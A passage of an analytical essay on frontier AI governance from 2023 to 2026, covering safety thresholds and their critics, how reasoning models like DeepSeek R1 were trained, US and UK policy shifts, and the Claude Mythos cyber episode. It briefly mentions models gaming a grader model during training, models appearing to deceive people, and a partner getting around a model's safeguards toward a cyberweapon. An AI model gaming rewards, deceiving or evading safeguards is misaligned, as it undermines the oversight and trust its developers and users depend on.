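The best choice here is an automatic short pause followed by a second test, and the worst is an automatic long pause, which is even worse than having no test. If the second test also raises an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 81 percent, but that test wrongly clears a tenth of the dangerous models that the first one caught. If the possible loss were large enough, such as human extinction, the long pause would be the best choice despite the false alarms.

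Anthropic's policy had roughly the recommended design. If a model set off a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write a new test, update the policy and resume training. The weakness is that the staff doing this second check worked for the company, which had a financial interest in ending the pause. The calculation depends on the two checks making independent errors, and here the errors would hardly be independent.

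The share of alarms that are true also depends on how common dangerous models are. It is 8 percent if only 1 percent of models are dangerous, and 69 percent if 20 percent are. A test will probably give its worst run of false alarms while models are still weak, so people may stop believing it just as it becomes reliable, a mistake similar to one Israel's commanders made in 1973.

### Objections at the time

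Critics' first complaint was that the thresholds were vague. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had published a policy at all but found it "very vague" in places. He thought the Critical thresholds were too high, and that the scheme depended on people honoring its spirit and not gaming the measurements. OpenAI called its risk levels "speculative", and its sample scorecard had "X%" where the test scores would go. Anthropic's phrase "substantially increase" was no clearer. Vague wording was forgivable in a first version, but a developer that wants to release a model will tend to interpret it in favor of release.

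MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* made the deeper objection that the companies never stated how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so nobody could check whether their safeguards were adequate. The objection is fair even if one doesn't share MIRI's view that disaster is the most likely outcome. A threshold implies some judgment about acceptable risk, and if a company won't state that judgment, outsiders have to take it on trust.

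Self-assessment was the most serious weakness. Each company wrote its own tests, ran them and judged the results. OpenAI promised independent audits, but left their timing to its advisory group, its leaders and its board. Anthropic promised to publish results where possible and to give its board a quarterly report on compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) still found external reviews "far from independent". With no stated penalty, a company that broke a promise mainly risked its reputation, and that risk is small when outsiders can't see whether the promise has been broken.

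The companies could also rewrite their promises. Anthropic had to consult a trust it had set up to oversee its mission, get its board's approval, and publish any change before acting on it. OpenAI's leaders could change theirs unless the board overruled them. The companies at Seoul said their approaches "may evolve". Kydland and Prescott had suggested a two-year delay before a new economic rule takes effect, so that nobody could change the rules to suit current conditions.

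The companies had a good reason not to copy them. The science was so new that many of the first tests were likely to look misguided within a year or two, and a fixed policy would have preserved the mistakes. But the companies could have let stricter rules take effect at once and delayed looser ones, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did. When Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, it extended the interval from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse (Anthropic 2026). That may well be true, but if looser rules had been subject to a delay, the company would have had to keep the three-month schedule while it made the argument.

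Some promises also allowed exceptions. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI, after consulting governments. Karnofsky described a broader escape clause that would apply when a developer not following the rules is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause might keep careful companies from losing to careless ones, but it could also release everyone from their promises in any close race, when the temptation to break them is strongest.

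*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers act on the thresholds they would have written a few years earlier. If they had set thresholds in 2020, it argues, models would already have crossed them, for instance by appearing to deceive people. Nobody can know what developers would have written in 2020, and hindsight makes the choice look easier than it was. But the proposal identifies a real temptation to place each new threshold just beyond what the latest model can do.

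## Late 2024 and 2025: reasoning models arrive as governments loosen their rules

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model that did far better than its predecessors at math, science and programming. Over the next ten months, as other reasoning models followed, California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The British and American AI testing institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names.

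### How reasoning models work

OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Both companies used reinforcement learning, the kind of training by reward that OpenAI also used for ChatGPT's updates. DeepSeek began with an ordinary language model, V3, and trained an experimental version called R1-Zero by repeating four steps:

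1. Give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a math question with a numerical answer or a programming task with test cases.
2. Have the model write 16 attempts, each with its reasoning followed by an answer.
3. Reward each attempt for a correct answer and for keeping to the required format.
4. Compare the attempts with one another, and adjust the model so that the better ones become more likely.

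The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16

Suppose a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving format aside. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems.

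At the start of training, V3 got 15.6 percent of the questions right on the 2024 AIME, a contest for America's strongest high school math students. After 10,400 rounds of training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, got 77.9 percent. Nobody had shown it how to reason, but its responses had grown to hundreds or thousands of words and word fragments, and it had begun to check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often.

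DeepSeek avoided using a second AI model to grade the reasoning, because in large-scale training a model tends to find ways to get high scores from such a grader without reasoning better. Without that grader, the method is harder to use for tasks like essay writing, because a computer can't check an essay as easily as a sum. R1-Zero was poor at writing and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, so DeepSeek gave the finished model, R1, further training on other kinds of text.

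The other change was to use more computation when answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 did better the longer it worked on a problem. It solved 74 percent of the AIME questions with one attempt at each, 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a scoring program chose from 1,000 attempts. A developer could now get better answers without training a larger model.

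### From GPT-4o to o3

OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024. The table compares it with o1 and with o3, a stronger reasoning model that OpenAI presented on December 20.

| Test | GPT-4o | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 12% | 74% (o1) |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions) | 51% | 77% (o1) |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 11th percentile | 89th percentile (o1) |
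| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 5% | 75.7% (o3) |

The o1 scores came from a version the public could not yet use. The early version OpenAI released in September solved 45 percent of the AIME questions. For some writing tasks, people did not prefer it to GPT-4o.

o3's score on the ARC-AGI puzzles surprised people most. The puzzles are easy for people and test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. ARC Prize, which runs the test, wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that language models had taken four years to go from 0 to 5 percent. o3 reached 87.5 percent in a configuration that used 172 times as much computation as its low-compute one. ARC Prize called this a "step-function increase" and told readers to update their intuitions about AI.

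It also gave reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the test's public training puzzles, which probably exaggerates o3's advantage over GPT-4o. A combination of cheap programs from a public competition had reached 81 percent on another set of the puzzles. The high-computation version of o3 cost an estimated $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would do one for about $5. ARC Prize did not consider o3 to be AGI and expected it to score under 30 percent on the next version of the test. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested.

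Reasoning models nevertheless kept improving. In July 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which forecasters in 2022 had thought very unlikely. By December 2026 the writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, had counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

The idea behind o1 was not secret. ARC Prize pointed out that Demis Hassabis had hinted in June 2023 that DeepMind was working on something similar. But some people still predicted a slowdown. *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib, 2024) collected several of these predictions, including a November 2024 Axios article on fading faith in ever-larger models. Training larger models may have been bringing smaller gains, but those who predicted a slowdown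 were wrong to assume that developers had no other way to improve them.

### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. A company outside the small group of American leaders had come close to o1's results within about four months. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, whereas DeepSeek published its method and let anyone download the model. It also improved the reasoning of several much smaller models by using R1 to train them.

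Much of this was public before January. Earlier in 2024, DeepSeek's researchers had published the 16-attempt comparison, which they designed to make reinforcement learning cheaper, and in December the company had described V3 and its low training cost. Anyone who had read both papers knew that DeepSeek had a strong model and an inexpensive way to improve it. Most investors hadn't read them, or hadn't seen what they meant for the companies they had invested in.

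Nvidia's shares fell 16.86 percent on January 27, a week after R1's release. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in history, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that shares of the chip designer Broadcom fell more than 19 percent and those of the manufacturer TSMC more than 15 percent. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could train a good model cheaply, AI companies would not need all the chips they were expected to buy.

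A fall of that size can be reasonable. If investors decide there is a one-in-three chance that a company will earn only half the profits they had expected, its shares should lose about 17 percent. But R1 was weak evidence for such a drop in profits, because reasoning models need more computation to answer each question. Suppose a company uses 50 units of computing to train its models and 50 to run them. If a new method cuts training to 5 units, total demand still rises if running the models takes more than 95 units, less than twice as much as before. R1-Zero's answers had lengthened by far more than that. Nvidia made a similar point the same day, calling R1 a perfect example of "Test Time Scaling", though it had reason to reassure investors in any case.

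Nvidia's shares recovered part of the loss the next day and passed their earlier level by the summer. The timing of the fall is better evidence of an overreaction than the recovery is, since sellers could not know how demand would turn out. The shares fell a week after R1 came out and about a month after the V3 paper, which is what Jones and Baumgartner would expect when people suddenly notice a subject they have neglected.

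Frazier and colleagues, who write on law and policy, overreacted to o3 in a different way. They concluded from it that AGI was inevitable and that Congress should no longer treat it as speculative. One test result, from a model that its testers said was not AGI, isn't enough to support those conclusions. Their better evidence was that o1 did substantially better than earlier models on questions about practical laboratory work. People had thought that answering these questions required hands-on experience, and the questions matter for biological weapons. Their proposals were milder than their paper's title suggested, and mostly involved gathering information, making developers more open and preparing for job losses. Those steps would have been worth taking even if AGI was fairly unlikely.

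### What governments did in the same months

California's bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost at least $100 million and used 10^26 operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Biden's order had set the same computation threshold for reporting. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut their models down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm.

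Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, seventeen days after OpenAI announced o1. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill could give people false confidence because it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored what a model was used for, and he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

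Reasoning models supported his first objection, because the smaller models distilled from R1 showed that a developer could cheaply transfer much of a large model's skill. The bill covered modified models only if the modification cost at least $10 million. But this was a reason to extend the bill to some smaller models, not to exempt the largest ones. If the required plan and tests had cost $5 million, they would have added at most 5 percent to the cost of any model covered. Developers had a better reason to object to the possible liability, because its cost was harder to estimate. In September 2025, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

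President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, 2025). Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made "global AI dominance" national policy. It directed officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that hindered that goal, and to produce an action plan within 180 days.

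Vice President JD Vance explained the policy to other governments at the Paris summit on February 11. In the speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He thought that when large companies asked for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would mainly protect those companies from competition. Biden's critics had raised the same fair question, but the answer depends on the rule. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle.

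Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, saying it lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. Three days after Vance's speech, ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The renamed institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a team on criminal misuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. He was mostly right, because the institute had concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks from the start and still tested the most capable models.

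The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. It would also assess foreign models and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

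MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the center had kept its core mission under a new name, while Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk toward speed and competition. Both have a point, because the center kept its tests but now also had to promote the industry it was testing. Promoting the industry could make its staff slower to report a danger, though the change of name and duties alone doesn't show whether it did.

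The White House released the action plan on July 23 under the title *Winning the Race*. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes its focus as American supremacy in a race with China. The first item under innovation in *America's AI Action Plan* was removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and the administration proposed restricting funding for states with burdensome AI laws. But the same list also included research on how models work and how to control them, and better ways to test them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, found six areas in which the plan would increase oversight or reduce risk.

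So governments loosened their rules less than they suggested in speeches, partly because they had few rules to loosen. SB 1047 never took effect, and Biden's order had mainly required developers to share information. In Europe, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on schedule. The clearest loss was the American requirement to report training and safety tests, which had been a small burden on developers. The government dropped it while capabilities were rising quickly.

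### Did officials notice, and did they believe it?

Officials may not have noticed the jump in capability, or they may have noticed it but not believed that it would lead to AGI. Either would be a failure of imagination. They may instead have believed it and chosen speed because they feared that China would reach AGI first. That would be a decision, which could be right or wrong.

At least some officials noticed AI's progress. Newsom wrote that AI's capabilities were growing "at an impressive pace", though he did not mention o1. Vance expected a new industrial revolution. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* credits a small team in Biden's White House with understanding early how computing power drove AI progress, and with restricting exports of advanced chips before most people saw why it mattered.

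Soon after leaving office, Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, discussed that team's beliefs with the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein. *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming* quotes Klein asking why officials who expected perhaps the most transformative technology in history within two or three years had done so little about it. Nearly everything they had asked of companies was voluntary. Buchanan answered that they had been "building a foundation" for the next administration, with chip controls and the AI Safety Institute. He thought officials could consistently expect AGI soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028, because they should understand a measure before taking it.

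One reader of the interview replied that the government could not really have believed it. He argued that anyone who did would nationalize the companies or ban the work, and that even a 10 percent chance of superintelligence by 2028 was reason enough. But a sincere believer could have rejected a ban because it would have been extremely costly and might not have worked abroad. Buchanan's answer does less to justify having no plan. Officials could have written down what they would do if a developer reported a model close to AGI. That would have taken only a few people's time, and they would not have had to act on the plan unless such a report came. His team had imagined AGI without working out what would follow from it, and the 9/11 Commission had criticized officials for much the same thing.

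There are other signs of disbelief. An unnamed policy adviser said that Congress, with some important exceptions, did not seem to believe companies that said they were building superintelligence (If Anyone Builds It, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, 2025). This account is secondhand and comes from the website of a book that campaigns against building superintelligence, but it fits how little Congress had done. Vance told the Paris summit that AI "will never replace human beings". He may have been reassuring voters, but if he meant it, he believed AI would be a very useful technology, not AGI.

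The case for a deliberate choice rests mainly on what the administration said about China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" in a statement from the White House (2025). Vance promised to keep American AI and chips out of the hands of "adversaries". Alarm over DeepSeek can't explain the revocation of Biden's order, though, because Trump revoked it on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before the markets reacted. General rivalry with China could explain it, but the reports that the order required had hardly slowed anyone down. An official who expected AGI and feared China would have wanted more information about what American models could do. Keeping CAISI's tests and funding research on control fit that view much better than dropping the reports did.

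Some of these decisions had little to do with AI's capabilities and might have been the same if o1 had never existed. Vance and Lutnick complained of censorship, Vance distrusted large companies that asked for regulation, and Newsom was protecting an industry that he said included 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Disbelief in AGI and a general dislike of regulation explain the looser rules of 2025 better than fear of China alone. The US government partly reversed course in 2026, after Claude Mythos, while the rivalry with China continued. If that rivalry had been the only reason for loosening the rules, a more capable American model should not have changed many minds.

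## April to July 2026: Claude Mythos and Washington's partial reversal

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, but did not release it generally, largely because of its skill at breaking into software. The Trump administration had spent 2025 loosening the few AI rules it had inherited, but within three months of the announcement, the administration had warned the banks, canceled and then signed an executive order on AI security, and used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

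### What Anthropic found, and whether a rule made it act

Anthropic gave its staff wide access to an early version on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems, the first such review it had held. In testing, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model found and exploited "zero-day" flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A zero-day flaw is one that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* puts the number of previously unknown flaws in the thousands, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

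The same skill is useful for repairing software and for attacking it. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to a small group of organizations for defensive work only, so that they could fix important software before similar models became widely available. The group included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

No rule required this decision. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that it "does not stem from" the requirements of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), then in its third version. Under that policy, Anthropic had weighed four dangers: known biological and chemical weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and AI that speeds up research. Cyberattacks were not among them, and the company judged the catastrophic risk low overall. It explained the decision by citing its test results rather than a law or a government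 order.

The most consequential decision to withhold a model since GPT-2 was discretionary. It was probably the right decision, and it shows the value of letting people act when no trigger has been met. But a less careful company with the same model could have sold it to anyone. OpenAI's 2023 framework did contain a suitable trigger, its High rating for cyberattacks.

### Whether the warning was marketing

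Saying that a product is too powerful to sell is also good advertising. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026), published two days later, qualified Anthropic's reason with the words "Whatever the truth of this claim". Yann LeCun, who had left Meta, later accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "ridiculous fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

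The suspicion was reasonable in April, when most people had only Anthropic's word for what the model could do, but it looks weaker given what well-informed outsiders did next. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for every lawful purpose, and the two were fighting in court. Yet Anthropic's engineers reportedly helped the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the same department, use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department had little reason to favor Anthropic, so the NSA's use of Mythos is good evidence of the model's abilities.

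CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that OpenAI soon had a model with abilities similar to those of Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber, and that it too first gave access to a select group of companies and agencies. This supports Anthropic's account of the danger, but it also means that Glasswing's members had less of a head start than they might have hoped. Anthropic had predicted that others would catch up within 18 months, and OpenAI took about two months at most.

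In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued against comparing Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. He reasoned that OpenAI had acted out of general caution, without knowing what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic had found specific flaws in software that nearly everyone uses. He predicted "chaos" if Anthropic had simply released Mythos, though nobody can check that. Anthropic's warning was well founded, and it also promoted the company.

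### The bank meeting

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Three days later, the Bank of Canada met Canada's big lenders. The following week, finance officials gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. War in the Middle East dominated their talks, but Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported that Mythos had "added a layer of dread" and raised far more questions than anyone could answer.

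The financial authorities responded in less than a day, while the White House took eight weeks to produce an executive order. The authorities were faster partly because Anthropic had privately briefed senior officials before the announcement, and many of the bankers happened to be in town already for a trade group meeting.

Existing institutions also made it easier to respond. Regulators already had a list of banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, so they knew which ones to call, and the Federal Reserve had examiners who knew how those banks worked. Regulators also already considered cyberattacks one of the industry's biggest risks and made banks hold some capital against them. Mythos made this familiar danger worse, and people could see that without accepting a forecast about AGI. Holding a meeting also took little effort, so even a small chance of preventing an attack would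 have justified it.

Officials took no other public action, and the meeting produced no rules, written record or official statement. The Yale Journal on Regulation article proposes that regulators say in advance which findings would justify such a meeting and give everyone present a written summary. Without a summary, a bank that later suffers an attack can't show what officials told it to do.

Senator Elizabeth Warren was harsher in a letter to Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She complained that he had "merely convened a meeting" and asked for access to the model while regulators kept cutting the number of bank examiners. She also objected to a proposed rule that would let examiners act on a weakness only if it was "likely" to cause a bank material harm, not merely if it could. Her objection is strong because the rule would consider the probability of a loss but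 not its size. A 5 percent yearly chance of a $20 billion loss is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, but nobody would call the loss likely.

### An order canceled and then signed

In early May, officials indicated they were considering government review of new models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* noted that Trump's officials had once mocked the idea. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested licensing models in roughly the way the government approves medicines. After the industry and other officials objected, the administration backed away from compulsory review, and by mid-May its draft order provided for a voluntary one, according to E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*.

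Trump was due to sign the order in front of technology executives on May 21, but the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying in. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had telephoned the president to warn that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Politico also reported that several chief executives couldn't come and had planned to send deputies.

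The canceled version would have kept the review voluntary, though accounts differ on this. The draft, printed in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, describes a "voluntary framework" and rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Both phrases reappear in the order that Trump signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes the canceled version as having "stricter requirements", and credits Sacks with securing a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one. The disagreement probably comes from confusing the draft with an idea from early May for a compulsory review, which never got into the draft.

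The signed order sets up the review as follows:

1. Several agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
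4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The draft had allowed 90 days in the third step. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, found only one other notable change, which routed consultation with the government's standards institute through the commerce secretary. In the order's text, the 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release that news reports often gave as the endpoint.

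One argument for the shorter window is that the government would have had fewer models to review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. If all six had qualified, the government would have been examining about six models at any one time under a 90-day review, and about two under a 30-day review.

The larger weakness in both versions was that the order had only three of the five parts of a trigger. It provided an indicator, a threshold to be set later and someone to decide, but no required action or penalty. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the day before the canceled ceremony that the order would put off the question of what to do if the review found a model dangerous, and the signed version left that question unanswered.

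### Eighteen days of export controls

The question came up ten days later, on Friday, June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models. One was Fable 5, a publicly available model released that week. The other was Mythos 5, the company's newest restricted model, which had weaker safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

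Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which requires a company to get a license before exporting something and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export.

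The two sides disagreed about the facts. Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. In April, when Anthropic wasn't selling the model to the public, it had stressed the danger much more readily.

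If Anthropic was right, the order prevented almost no harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Even if Sacks was right, the order was a poor measure. Americans can misuse a model as easily as foreigners can, and the ban shut out foreign staff who might have helped repair the fault, along with allied governments and companies that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. A request to suspend only Fable until Anthropic repaired the fault would have dealt with the danger with much less disruption, and by Sacks's account officials had first asked for something like that. They had no rule that let them insist on it, so they used export law.

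On June 26 the government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and dealing with them, according to a letter described by DW. In the same week OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

On May 26, seventeen days before the letter, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a threat arrived, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Trump then signed the order before the letter was sent, but a voluntary review before release did not help with a model that was already on sale.

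### CAISI is told to stop publishing

In April the White House removed the new head of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, after four days in the job. He was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. On May 5 the center announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Commerce later deleted the web page about the new agreements, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported. The June order then gave the decisive role to the NSA and made CAISI's parent institute one of several bodies to be consulted.

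On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the report.

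Members of both parties took the reported instruction seriously. In a June 26 letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross to let the center publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd 2026). In August, Democratic Congressman Ro Khanna asked Commerce to justify the block (Khanna 2026). The instruction is well reported but not officially confirmed. It can't have been a complete ban, because in July the center and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

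Some secrecy is defensible, since a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers, and the NSA knows far more about hacking than a small standards office does. But Budd pointed out that CAISI's reports had also warned American companies about security flaws in Chinese models. When tests are classified, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to companies they like and dislike. Unequal treatment was a real concern after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. CAISI was also easy to sideline because no statute sets out its duties, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI's next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

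### How much had changed

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a "sharp change". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the June directives as a turn toward caution, about seventeen months after Trump revoked Biden's order. CSIS argued instead that worry about Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach". It noted that the leading developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order mainly extended this practice to more agencies.

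CSIS was right about the order, but it was writing before June 12, after which nobody could maintain that the administration was leaving developers alone. The rules had hardly changed, since a company could still release a model without telling anyone, but the administration had become willing to pull a model off the world market with a letter sent on a Friday evening. The Next Web (2026) reported that some AI executives thought this more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. The reports that Biden's order had required were no longer mandatory, so officials knew about Mythos in advance only because Anthropic chose to tell them.

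The sudden activity fits Jones and Baumgartner's account of neglected subjects, but such bursts don't always produce lasting results. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue* cites a July Bloomberg report that Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator to vet AI models. Such a regulator would have been a real reversal. But Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that by September the NSA's threshold, due on August 1, appeared to be late, and officials had substantially scaled back the order's clearinghouse for software flaws.

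## 2025 and 2026: the triggers meet real models

The NSA was still working on its threshold in the summer of 2026, but the leading developers already had their own, many dating from 2023. In 2025, their models began to reach these thresholds, or to come so close that the companies could not tell whether the models had crossed them.

### A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic's RSP required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below that threshold to release without them. But the model had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to apply the safeguards to its next frontier model whether or not that model turned out to need them. The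 company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it wanted the safeguards ready before the policy required them and expected the first version to need work.

That next model, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025. It clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed unlike any model they had tried. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that it had. It said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

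Doubt was enough to require stronger safeguards because Anthropic had changed its policy in October 2024. Under the first version, a model needed them if it did well enough on tests chosen in advance. Under the second, a model needed them unless Anthropic could make the case that it was well below the threshold. A month before Anthropic acted on its doubt, OpenAI had gone ahead with HH despite its testers' doubts.

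The policy probably changed what Anthropic did. The company had published a threshold, saw its models approaching it and started on the safeguards one model early. Anthropic later wrote that the policy had pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests. This is the company's own account. No outsider could have forced Anthropic to act, since its own staff interpreted the tests and decided what to do next.

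It helped that the safeguards were affordable. Suppose a model past the threshold would cause $10 billion of harm on average, and either safeguards or a pause would prevent all of it. Safeguards that cost $100 million are then worth having if the chance that the model is past the threshold is above 1 percent. A $5 billion pause is worth it only if that chance is above 50 percent. "We cannot rule it out" is a good reason to take an inexpensive precaution, but it justifies an expensive one only when the possible loss is much larger.

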